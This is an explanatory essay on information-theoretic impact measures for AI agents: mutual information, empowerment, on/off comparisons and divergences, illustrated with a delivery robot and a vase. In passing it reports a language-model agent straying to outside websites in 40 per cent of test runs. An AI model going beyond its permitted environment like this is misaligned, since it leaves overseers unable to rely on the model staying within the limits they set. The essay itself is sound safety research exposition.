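# Mutual information between an agent's actions and future world states as a measure of impact

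## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an agent's behaviour changes the world. AI safety researchers study such measures because they want to give an artificial agent a reason to leave the rest of the world alone while it does its task. One candidate comes from information theory, the mathematical study of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. It is the mutual information between the agent's actions and later states of the world, which is the average number of bits by which learning what the agent did reduces an observer's uncertainty about how the world turned out. The measure is zero when the agent's choices make no difference to what the observer should expect.

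### The side-effect problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose job is to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. The robot learns by reinforcement, so it comes to favour whatever behaviour earns the most reward, and its reward depends only on the box. If knocking over the vase is quicker than going round it, the robot will probably knock it over. The broken vase is a side effect, a change the agent causes that its task did not call for.

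A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can penalise the robot for breaking it. But the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. A reward function that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, so an agent that optimises it may disrupt them badly for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be harmful on average, since the current state of the world partly reflects what people want.

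Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that an agent could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or rid a patient of cancer by killing her. Designers can add safety clauses to the goal, but a more powerful agent has more ways to do damage and so needs more clauses.

Impact measures are an attempt to limit an agent's side effects without listing every forbidden one. Eliezer Yudkowsky sets out the reasoning in *low impact*, an encyclopedia entry. Which variables matter, and which changes to them are bad, depends on complicated human values, so a list of forbidden effects has no simple core. Such a list also gives no protection against effects its author forgot. "Have fewer side effects" might be a simpler notion, and designers might be able to define it or train an agent to respect it without first writing down everything people care about. Yudkowsky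 adds that nobody yet knows how to state it compactly.

The obvious definitions fail. One definition counts the variables that the agent affects. But every act, even switching a transistor, slightly influences everything that a light signal from it could reach, so all actions get the same maximal score and the penalty does not favour any of them. A second definition measures the distance between the world's current state and its state at the start. This requires a definition of distance between states, and Amodei and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on which one is chosen. For example, a spinning fan is a constant feature of a room under one description and always changing under another.

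### Penalty and baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein write the objective of a low-impact agent as

U = u − μR

Here u is the utility the agent gets from its task, R is the impact measure, and μ is a weight that sets how much impact matters relative to the task. The subtracted term μR is the impact penalty. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 by a short path and 9 by a slow one, and that R is 1 for the short path and 0 for the slow one. Without a penalty, the agent takes the short path. With any μ above 1, the short path is worth less than 9 after the penalty, so the agent takes the slow path.

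Armstrong and Levinstein want the task utility u to have an upper bound that the agent can nearly reach without much difficulty. For example, a paperclip factory's utility could rise with each clip up to a thousand and then stay flat. If u had no upper bound, a large enough gain on the task would outweigh any amount of impact. They put no bound on the impact penalty R.

Impact also depends on a baseline, the course of events with which the agent's effects are compared. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews three choices of baseline and the problems with each.

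The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. But the world changes even when the agent does nothing. If a resident moves the vase to another table, a robot penalized for every departure from the initial state has a reason to move it back. Naiff and Goel call this interference.

A designer can instead compare outcomes with the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which the AI was never turned on. The robot is then not penalized for the resident's rearrangements, but it gains a reason to offset, meaning to reverse its own effects even when the reversal does harm. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that cures cancer and then kills a corresponding number of people to keep the planet's death rate unchanged. Some offsetting is desirable, since a robot that opens a door to fetch the groceries should close it again.

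The remaining option compares what would follow from the agent's next action with what would follow if it stopped acting now. This avoids interference and much of the offsetting, but stopping can be harmful. A self-driving car that stops acting halfway round a bend will crash. The comparison must also run far enough into the future to include delayed effects.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

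Measuring R in bits requires a few definitions, which coins are enough to illustrate. The entropy of a variable X is its uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a two-headed coin has 0 bits, and a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time has 0.811 bits. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, derives the entropy formula by asking how short a code that reports the outcomes can be on average. A good code uses fewer bits for common results than for rare ones, so it can report a long series of tosses of the quarter-heads coin in about 0.811 bits per toss.

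Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the uncertainty that remains in Y, on average, for someone who knows X. The chain rule connects the two:

H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X)

Suppose we toss a fair coin X. If it lands heads, we toss a second fair coin Y. If it lands tails, we place Y tails up. X has an entropy of 1 bit. Y has an entropy of 1 bit after heads and 0 after tails, so the average, H(Y|X), is 0.5 bits, and the pair has an entropy of 1.5 bits. Someone who sees only Y finds heads a quarter of the time, so H(Y) is 0.811 bits.

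Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

Divergence is the average number of bits wasted by using a code made for Q when outcomes really follow P. For a fair coin P and a quarter-heads coin Q, it is 0.208 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.189 bits, so divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. *Entropy in Science of Science* (2025) lists its main properties: it is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same. It is infinite when P allows an outcome that Q rules out.

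Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

For the two coins above it is 0.811 − 0.5, or 0.311 bits. Bédard shows that the quantity is symmetric, so that Y is exactly as informative about X as X is about Y, and that it is zero if and only if the two are independent. It is also an average of divergences:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x) D(P(Y|x)‖P(Y))

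If the first coin lands heads, the second coin is fair, and its distribution diverges by 0.208 bits from the average distribution, in which heads has probability 1/4. If the first coin lands tails, the second always shows tails, and the divergence is 0.415 bits. The mean of the two divergences is again 0.311 bits.

This second form contains a baseline for measuring impact. With actions as X and the future as Y, the formula compares the future that follows each action with the average future over all the actions the agent might have taken, so it needs no "do nothing" action. Averaging also avoids a problem that Armstrong and Levinstein met when they considered using divergence to compare worlds with the AI on against worlds with it off. They gave up the idea because each group of worlds is impossible under the other condition, which makes the divergence infinite. An average over actions gives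 nonzero probability to any future that one of those actions makes possible, so mutual information between a finite set of actions and the future stays finite.

Sometimes an observer already knows a third variable. *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) defines conditional mutual information as

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

The third variable can raise or lower the amount. Toss two fair coins separately, and let Z be whether they match. The coins share no information by themselves. To someone who knows Z, each coin reveals the other completely, and they share 1 bit. If X, Y and Z are instead three copies of a single toss, X and Y share 1 bit by themselves and none given Z. A chain rule holds here as well:

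I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

In the matching example, the right-hand side is 0 + 1. Adding I(X;Y) and I(X;Z) would instead give zero, although Y and Z together determine X. Adding up bits over several parts of the world can therefore give the wrong total.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot delivering a parcel in a house makes two independent choices, each between two equally likely options. B is the room that gets the parcel, the kitchen or the study. P is the path, short or long. The action A is the pair (B, P), which has four equally likely values and an entropy of 2 bits. A vase beside the short path breaks on half of the trips along that path and never on trips along the long one.

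Afterwards an observer can look at three things. T is the room that holds the parcel, and it always equals B. V is whether the vase is broken. W is the weather, which is wet or dry with equal probability whatever the robot does.

| Variable | Entropy (bits) | Entropy given A (bits) | Mutual information with A (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, room with the parcel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| V, vase broken or intact | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
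| W, weather | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot's choice determines the parcel's position, so learning A removes the whole bit of uncertainty about T. The vase behaves like the second coin in the example above. It breaks on a quarter of all trips, so H(V) is 0.811 bits. The vase has an even chance of breaking when the robot goes the short way, and its state is certain when the robot goes the long way. Knowing A therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, and I(A;V) is 0.311 bits. All of that comes from P, since the choice of room does not affect the vase. The weather is as uncertain as the parcel's position, but it contributes nothing because knowing A does not help predict it.

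By the chain rule, the three variables together share 1.311 bits with the action. The separate figures can be summed in this case because T, V and W are independent of one another. The other 0.689 bits of the robot's choice cannot be recovered, because an observer who finds the vase intact should still give the short path a probability of one third.

For V, the long path has a divergence of 0.415 bits and the short path only 0.208, although only the short path endangers the vase. By this measure, the long path shifts the observer's forecast further, from a 25 per cent chance of breakage to none. The average of the two, 0.311 bits, therefore measures how much the vase's fate depends on the robot's choice, but a single action's divergence does not measure the damage that action does.

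### Where the proposal came from

Stuart Armstrong published an early form of the idea around 2012 in a forum post, *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed*. His first example is a chess game against the computer Deep Blue, in which a human player can predict very little except their own defeat. Similarly, anyone facing a superintelligent AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips knows one overwhelmingly important fact about the future, the AI's goal. By contrast, Armstrong argued, knowing the motivation of a reduced-impact AI should not be particularly important, and the world should look much the same without it.

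One of his suggestions was to require that the AI's existence be much less informative about the future than the rest of the available evidence, but he could not find a good way to measure this. Much of the evidence is repetitive. For example, one more cat video adds almost nothing to twenty trillion others. But compressing the repetition away seems to make every remaining bit count the same, whether it concerns the next president or a plant in the back garden.

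Armstrong and Levinstein returned to this idea in 2015, arguing that an AI is high-impact if an observer would learn much more about the future from knowing whether it was turned on than from a generic piece of information. Their formula measures how much this knowledge could change the expected value of any utility function in a large collection, rather than counting bits. Naiff and Goel later restated the idea for actions, comparing knowing that the agent took a given action with knowing that it did nothing.

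Amodei and colleagues brought mutual information into the discussion under the heading "Penalize Influence". They wanted agents to avoid positions from which they could easily cause side effects. For example, a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. They started from empowerment, which is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's potential actions and later states, across all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, but would have more if it had the key. Researchers usually try to increase empowerment, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still derives rewards from it. Amodei and colleagues proposed penalizing it instead, but conceded that the idea "as written would not quite work", chiefly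 because empowerment, measured in bits, reflects precision of control more than size of effect.

In 2017 a short, admittedly off-the-cuff forum post suggested the same reversal for agents that also have an ordinary reward. A reader replied that such an agent needs to have large effects on the parts of the world its task concerns, so the penalty should cover most, but not all, dimensions of the outcome.

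The better-known impact measures since then use quantities other than mutual information. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes relative reachability, which penalises an agent for losing the ability to reach states, and attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. The paper builds on attainable utility preservation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies information measures of influence to the power of people, and proves that the information a person's behaviour actually generates about outcomes never exceeds the person's capacity to generate it.

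### Why count bits

Mutual information depends only on probabilities, so nobody has to define a distance between states of the world or decide how moving furniture compares with breaking a vase. The names and units of the outcomes don't matter either. Bédard proves that processing a variable cannot increase the information it shares with another. A reversible recoding must therefore leave the amount unchanged, since otherwise either the recoding or its reversal would increase it. The spinning fan is no longer a puzzle because, if it spins the same way whatever the robot does, it contributes zero bits under either description.

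Events that happen regardless of what the agent does also add nothing to a penalty on mutual information. A robot penalized for the world's distance from its initial state has an incentive to stop the rain if it can, but a penalty on mutual information creates no such incentive, because rain that falls independently of the robot's choices carries no information about them.

The formula is also the same in every environment. It uses a set of possible actions, a set of possible outcomes and the probabilities that connect them, whether the outcomes are positions on a chessboard, temperatures in a chemical plant or the contents of a database. Yudkowsky's entry shows that this generality is much harder to achieve with a measure of distance. A penalty on the movement of atoms would drop to zero as soon as the AI adopted a physics with only quarks, unless the designers had found a notion of distance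 that carries over between models of the world.

Another attraction of mutual information is that it can discount chaotic effects. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They argue that the breakfast should not count as high impact even though it affected the outcome, since many other small events could have decided an election that close. Mutual information gives the same result as long as the observer cannot work out beforehand which breakfast favours which candidate.

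Yudkowsky is uneasy about counting only foreseeable effects, and asks whether it would then be acceptable to release poison so long as nobody knows who will be hurt. Measured by mutual information, the poison's impact depends on what the observer looks at. In a city of a million people, an agent might be equally likely to release or withhold a poison that raises the monthly rate of illness from 1 to 1.1 per cent, with residents falling ill independently. The health of any one resident then shares less than a ten-thousandth of a bit with the agent's choice. But the poison raises the total number of patients by about a thousand, ten times the total's usual random variation, so the total shares almost one full bit with the choice.

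## Deciding which choices count and how probable each one is

The delivery robot's 0.311 bits rested on the assumption that it takes the short path on half its trips. Mutual information always needs an assumption of this kind, because the formula averages over actions and an average needs weights. If the robot takes the short path with probability q, the vase breaks with probability q/2, and the information shared by path and vase is

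I(P;V) = h(q/2) − q

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x.

| Probability of the short path | Probability that the vase breaks | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.186 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.311 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.093 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The expected damage rises all the way down the table, while the information peaks and then falls back to zero.

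An analyst can take the probabilities of the agent's actions from its actual behaviour, or find the probabilities that maximise the mutual information. The analyst can also ignore the individual actions and consider only whether the agent was on or off. These options produce different measures.

### On-policy information

On-policy information takes its weights from the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a policy π it is

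I_π(A;V) = Σ π(a) D(P(V|a)‖P_π(V))

where P_π(V) is the forecast of someone who knows the policy but not which action the agent took. If the robot always takes the short path, this forecast is an even chance of breakage. Learning that the robot did take the short path leaves the forecast as it was, so the information is zero, even though the robot breaks the vase on half its trips. A robot that burned the house down on every trip would also score zero.

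The information between actions and outcomes can never exceed the entropy of the actions, so it is zero for a fully predictable agent. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this bound to a writing assistant. A person has little influence on the text when typing a predictable word, so the assistant learns to fill in the predictable stretches.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, draw a related distinction between potential empowerment, the influence an agent could have, and actual empowerment, the influence it has left once its preferences have narrowed its options. A footballer can send the ball almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal a player who wants to score has only one option. Their simulated agent looks for cheese in a small maze and always makes the same moves, so its actual empowerment is always zero.

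An agent's actions can also vary because its instructions vary. Suppose the robot follows orders exactly, and the residents ask for the kitchen and the study equally often. The resident who gave the order already knows what the robot will do, so for that resident the action and the parcel's position share no information. For a neighbour who did not hear the order, they share 1 bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves a general version of this for people acting in a simulated world. A person who pursues a known goal without randomness generates no information, and a person who pursues one of N equally likely goals without randomness generates at most log₂ N bits.

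On-policy information also depends on what the observer already knows. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its actions reveal a lot about which room it is in, but an observer who already knows the room learns almost nothing from them about what happens next. A figure for on-policy information is therefore hard to interpret without a statement of what the observer knows.

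Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured on-policy information in agents built from language models. Given the agent's current state, they compared forecasts of a later state with and without knowledge of its next action, then averaged over the states the agent visited. They picked the later state a random number of steps ahead, with nearer steps more likely. In a text-based grid puzzle, the estimate was 0.19 bits for agents prompted to reason before acting and 0.01 bits for agents that were not. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, the figures were 0.29 and 0.09 bits. Agents with higher estimates generally earned more reward.

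That is consistent with the zero score of a predictable agent, because Song and colleagues gave the agents randomly chosen goals and left the goals out of the calculation. Even an agent that headed straight for its goal therefore acted differently from one run to the next.

In some of Song and colleagues' tests, a higher information score did not mean better performance. One test used Qwen models of three sizes as customer-service agents for a simulated shop, where they completed only 3 to 7 per cent of the tasks. The smaller models scored higher because they invented many different invalid commands, which produced many different error messages. In another test, a Qwen model was supposed to work on a copy of the forum Reddit but went to outside websites in 40 per cent of its runs, which raised its score while it failed its tasks. Song and colleagues treat this result as a weakness in the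 score as a measure of capability. The score looks better as a measure of impact, because an overseer would want to know about side effects such as leaving the test site.

On-policy information is useful for describing what an agent does when its behaviour varies. In one experiment, Song and colleagues hid an administrator's username and password on a website and left the agent to find them. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094 (the negative value is an artefact of the estimation method). The estimator was given no information that logging in mattered. But on-policy information poorly measures the damage done by an agent whose behaviour is fixed, and penalising it would reward an agent for becoming predictable.

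### Channel capacity and empowerment

Empowerment, which Amodei and colleagues proposed to penalise, is a channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution over the actions could produce. It depends on the available actions and their consequences, and the agent's policy plays no part in it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined it as the capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings. For a sequence of n actions starting at time t, the definition is

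E = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ)

where S is the sensor reading after the last action and the maximum is over all probability distributions on whole sequences. The agent chooses its sequence without responding to what it senses on the way. Allowing it to respond can only raise the maximum.

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculate empowerment for an agent on an infinite square grid. The agent can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and it senses its own position. Since its moves never fail, its empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach, which is log₂ 5 (2.32 bits) for one step, log₂ 13 (3.70 bits) for two and 5.93 bits for five. A nearby box that the agent can push and see can raise the five-step value to 7.79 bits, because the agent can then also choose where the box ends up.

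Klyubin and colleagues deliberately count only the influence an agent can perceive through its sensors. This is too narrow for side effects, since a robot may break a vase it cannot see. But they also allow replacing the sensor reading with any function of the variables downstream of the actions, such as the state of the vase.

The capacity from the robot's path to the vase is 0.322 bits, the peak in the table above, reached when the robot takes the short path with probability 0.4. The best probability is below one half because only the short path has an uncertain result, so someone using the vase to send messages would choose it a little less often. The capacity grows if the robot makes several trips before anyone looks. If each short trip has an even chance of breaking an intact vase, the capacity is 0.558 bits after two trips and 0.723 after three, and it approaches 1 bit with more trips.

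All these figures measure what the robot could do. A robot that always takes the short path has the same capacity, 0.322 bits, as one that always takes the long path, although only the first ever breaks anything. Klyubin and colleagues describe empowerment as the agent's potential to change the world, and note that this generally differs from the change it actually makes. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, add that the distribution that achieves the capacity is used only to score a state. An agent that seeks empowerment may like to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but it won't jump if the fall would leave it with fewer options.

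Capacity and on-policy information can rank two situations in opposite orders. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives an example in which a person with one of four goals gets three moves. A robot assistant can either give the person control of seven switches that are irrelevant to every goal or allow the moves that achieve the goals. The person's capacity is 9 bits with the switches and 3.70 bits with the useful moves. But a person pursuing a goal has no reason to touch the switches, so their on-policy information is 0 bits with the switches, compared with 2 bits with the useful moves.

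The gap was much smaller in 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations from the same work, in which every outcome was a possible goal for someone. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, and people pursuing goals generated 0.497 bits. Song and colleagues found that in language models, on-policy information fell further below capacity as the puzzles became more complex.

Capacity is most useful before an agent acts, when a designer decides which tools to give it or which rooms to let it enter. A capacity of zero guarantees that no choice among the listed actions affects the variable in question, whatever policy the agent follows. A high capacity is weaker evidence because it may reflect options the agent will never use.

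### True dynamics and believed dynamics

The capacity depends on the probability of each outcome after each action, and the agent may be wrong about these probabilities. Wilson and colleagues call the capacity under the true probabilities objective empowerment, and the capacity under the agent's beliefs subjective empowerment. If the delivery robot believes that the short path is harmless, its subjective empowerment over the vase is zero, and if it believes that one short trip in ten breaks the vase, it is 0.055 bits. The objective empowerment is 0.322 bits in both cases. An agent that computes its impact penalty from inaccurate beliefs will therefore get the penalty wrong.

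Salge and Polani found a similar dependence in a simulated robot that shuts down when a person comes too close. They computed the robot's empowerment at each point in a room under two models of how the person would move. Changing only the model changed which points had high or low empowerment.

Beliefs can matter even when the agent's model is correct, because the agent may be missing a fact. Wilson and colleagues use a maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other, placed at random. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Going left or right is final. At the start, left and right lead to the same forecast, an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent has only two distinguishable options and 1 bit of empowerment. After it sees the cue, all three actions have different predictable results, so it has log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If it goes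 left or right first, it has no influence over what it sees next, so its empowerment is zero.

The extra 0.585 bits come entirely from knowing where the cheese is. Someone who knew this at the start could have computed 1.585 bits then, because left, right and cue would already have had three different predictable results. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by computing n-step empowerment separately for each combination of what the agent observes and what it believes about what it cannot observe.

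An overseer who wants to know what an agent could do to the world should compute empowerment from the true dynamics, or the best available model of them. Subjective empowerment, which is computed from the agent's own model, helps explain the agent's decisions. A large difference between the two values means the agent has influence it doesn't know about or believes it has influence that it lacks.

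### The on/off comparison

Suppose the delivery robot is so heavy that driving along either path shakes the floor and gives the vase a 50% chance of breaking. The choice of path makes no difference to the vase, so the on-policy information and the capacity are both zero. But the vase would have been safe if the robot had stayed switched off. The measure can capture this effect only if the choices include whether to run the robot.

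Armstrong and Levinstein consider the choice of whether to turn the AI on. They write X for the event that it is turned on and ¬X for the event that it is not. To make both possible, they imagine that the start signal passes along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal.

Their measure of the importance of knowing X, described earlier in words, has the formula

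R = max |E(u′|S,X) − E(u′|S,¬X)|

Here u′ is a utility function from a large collection U, and S is a set of facts drawn from a large collection F, all compatible with both X and ¬X. R is the largest difference, over all combinations of u′ and S, between the expected utility of the future with the AI on and with it off. Armstrong and Levinstein want U to cover almost everything people might care about, along with other functions in case the designers overlooked something. They exclude functions that depend directly on whether the AI is on.

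One utility function is 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. If the robot always takes the short path, the expected value of this function is 0.5 with the robot on and 1 with it off, so R is at least 0.5.

The sets of facts can reveal effects that would otherwise cancel out. Suppose a robot flips a light switch, and an observer has no idea whether the light was on beforehand. The observer gives the light an even chance of being on afterwards, whether or not the robot ran. Once the observer learns that the light was off that morning, they expect it to be on if the robot ran and off if it didn't. Plain mutual information between X and the light is zero here, while R is 1 for a utility function that values the light at 1 when on and 0 when off.

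Unlike mutual information, R does not depend on how likely the AI is to be on, and it is measured in units of utility. It can therefore give more weight to a death than to a broken vase, but the functions in U need a common scale, or the functions with the largest numbers will dominate the result. R is also the worst case over all those functions and facts, whereas mutual information is an average. The formula has no term for the importance of other facts, so comparing X with a generic fact requires a separate calculation.

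A designer who prefers a measure in bits can compute the mutual information between X and the future. If the original robot, with the vase at risk only on the short path, always takes that path when on, the vase breaks half the time with the robot on and never with it off. The formula from the start of this section then applies, with P(on) in place of q. The information is 0.311 bits if P(on) is 0.5, but only 0.0099 bits if P(on) is 0.99.

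The robot is equally destructive in both cases, but an observer who is already 99 per cent sure it is on learns almost nothing from hearing that it is. Hearing that it is off would be informative, with a divergence of 0.986 bits, but this happens only one time in a hundred. With P(on) at 0.999999, the information falls to about a millionth of a bit. The designers could reduce the measured impact just by fitting a more reliable switch.

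Armstrong and Levinstein want P(X) to be almost 1, since people who build an AI intend to use it. This is not a problem for their own measures, which are built from conditional probabilities that do not depend on P(X). The baseline, the world given ¬X, still needs care because if the signal failed, the designers would probably try again, and that world would soon contain the AI too.

### Comparing the two futures directly

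When the AI is almost certain to be on, the natural solution is to compare the conditional distributions P(V|on) and P(V|off) without weighting them by P(on). For the robot that always takes the short path, the vase has an even chance of breaking under P(V|on) and no chance under P(V|off). There are several ways to turn this difference into a number.

Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the two distributions with equal weights to get a mixture M, and then averages their divergences from M:

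JS = ½ D(P(V|on)‖M) + ½ D(P(V|off)‖M)

The result is again 0.311 bits, because this is the mutual information with P(on) set to 0.5, as if a fair coin had decided whether to run the robot. The measure ranges from 0 bits, when the two futures are identical, to 1 bit, when the outcome always reveals whether the robot was on.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Here it is 0.5, because the robot raises the probability of a broken vase from 0 to 0.5. Someone who initially thought the robot was equally likely to be on or off, and could see only the vase, would guess correctly 75 per cent of the time. In the importance measure, R equals the total variation if U contains every function with values between 0 and 1 and S is empty.

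Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures is close to total variation. They sort possible worlds into cells and take the largest difference in any single cell's probability between the AI being on and off. With only two cells, broken and intact, this equals the total variation of 0.5. With many cells, it can be far smaller than the total variation. If the future is spread evenly over a thousand cells when the AI is on and over a different thousand when it is off, the total variation is 1, but no cell's probability changes by more than 0.001. Since Armstrong and Levinstein want to use millions or billions of variables, which would create vastly more cells, total variation seems the safer choice.

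Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a different result in each direction. D(P(V|on)‖P(V|off)) is infinite because a broken vase is impossible with the robot off, so a single broken vase proves that the robot was on. D(P(V|off)‖P(V|on)) is 1 bit because an intact vase is twice as likely with the robot off as with it on.

The divergence from on to off is no longer infinite if the vase can break without the robot, but its value then depends heavily on a very small probability. If a cat would have broken the vase one time in a thousand, the divergence is 4.0 bits. If the cat would have broken it one time in a million, the divergence is 9.0 bits. Few designers could tell which of these probabilities is right. The choice hardly affects the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0.306 bits in the first case and 0.311 bits in the second.

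Kullback–Leibler divergence is still useful for measuring how quickly evidence accumulates. Suppose these robots serve separate houses and are either all on or all off. Each intact vase doubles the odds that they are off, so four intact vases multiply the odds by 16. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a similar measure, based on how much of the future an observer must sample before the expected likelihood ratio passes 10. A smaller required sample means a larger impact, so a penalty based on this measure would have to increase as the sample shrinks.

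### Choosing a version

The values below are for the original robot when it always takes the short path.

| Version | Question it answers | Value for the vase | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy information | How much do variations in the agent's behaviour show up in the world? | 0 bits | To describe an agent whose behaviour varies, using records of what it did |
| Capacity, true dynamics | How much influence could the agent's choices have? | 0.322 bits | To decide which tools, places or permissions to give an agent |
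| Capacity, believed dynamics | How much influence does the agent believe its choices could have? | 0.322 bits if its beliefs are correct | To explain the agent's decisions or find errors in its model |
| Importance of knowing X | How much could the AI being on change the expected value of the future, by any of many standards? | At least 0.5 on a utility scale from 0 to 1 | When a broad collection of utility functions with a common scale is available |
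| On/off information | How much does an observer learn about the future from hearing whether the agent is on? | 0.311 bits at P(on) = 0.5; 0.0099 at 0.99 | When there is real doubt about whether the agent is on |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | How different are the on and off futures, in bits? | 0.311 bits | When the agent is predictable or almost certain to be on |
| Total variation | By how much can the agent being on change the probability of any event? | 0.5 | When a limit on changes in probability is easier to interpret than bits |
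| Kullback–Leibler divergence, on to off | How strongly does the on future, on average, count as evidence that the agent is on? | Infinite | When the baseline gives reliable probabilities even to rare events |

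## Deciding which world variables to read, and when

The values in the table above all concern a single variable, the vase. A designer who does not know beforehand what might break must decide which parts of the world to read. Every action leaves a trace near the agent, so reading everything soon afterwards reveals what the agent did, whether or not it caused harm. For example, the delivery robot's wheel counter differs between the short path and the long one. Someone who inspects the whole house straight after a delivery can therefore work out both of the robot's choices and gets 2 bits. They would get the same 2 bits if the house had no vase, or if driving along the short path set fire to the curtains.

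The alternative is to read distant variables, parts of the world that many causal steps separate from the agent's actions, in space or in time. Most traces fade before they get that far. The wheel counter resets, and the tracks in the carpet disappear. Whatever survives is a candidate for impact that matters. (The parcel's position may survive too, but it is a task variable, which needs separate treatment.)

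Armstrong and Levinstein suggest variables as unrelated as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. With enough of them, an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some. They exclude variables too closely tied to whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption. The whole county's consumption is acceptable if the AI's share is too small to detect among the usual variation. They concede that an extremely powerful AI could set all these variables to any values it wanted, so the method has to stop an AI before it becomes that powerful.

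AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*) that people care about effects on large-scale things and not about the rattling of air molecules. He hopes to find these large-scale variables without listing them. He hypothesizes that they mostly consist of the information about a thing that reaches distant parts of the world.

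### Information cannot grow along a chain

Let A be the action, X the state of the world one step away and Y its state two steps away, and suppose that A affects Y only through X. Then

I(A;Y) ≤ I(A;X)

This is the data processing inequality. To prove it, use the chain rule to split the information that A shares with X and Y together in two ways:

I(A;X,Y) = I(A;X) + I(A;Y|X)

I(A;X,Y) = I(A;Y) + I(A;X|Y)

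Someone who knows X learns nothing more about A from Y, so I(A;Y|X) is zero. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(A;X) = I(A;Y) + I(A;X|Y)

The last term cannot be negative, which proves the inequality. That term is also the exact amount of information lost between X and Y.

A chain of relays shows how quickly information can be lost. The first relay receives a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each relay flips the bit with probability 0.1 before passing it on. After n relays, the bit is wrong with probability p = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2 and carries 1 − h(p) bits of information about the original, where h(p) is again the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

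| Relays | Probability that the bit is wrong | Information left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.320 |
| 5 | 0.336 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.494 | 0.0001 |

Each relay is 90 per cent reliable, but after ten of them a reader does only slightly better than chance. Late in the chain, each further relay removes about 36 per cent of the remaining mutual information.

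Information travels much further if something copies it and corrects the errors. If each relay received three separately garbled copies of the message and passed on the majority version, it would make a mistake only 2.8 per cent of the time, and 0.242 bits would survive ten relays. Written records and genes last for similar reasons.

Wentworth's telephone theorem, named after the children's game, describes how information about an original message changes as it passes along a long chain. The information can only decrease, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. After that, each step passes on the remaining information almost perfectly. Wentworth proves that only quantities that carry over exactly from one step to the next, or come ever closer to doing so, can hold this remaining information. In a sealed box of gas, for example, the number of molecules and the total energy stay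 constant, while the positions of individual molecules soon become unpredictable. One reader objected that the mathematics is close to a tautology, since a quantity that can only fall must stop falling somewhere. Even so, the theorem gives designers a reason to look for conserved quantities.

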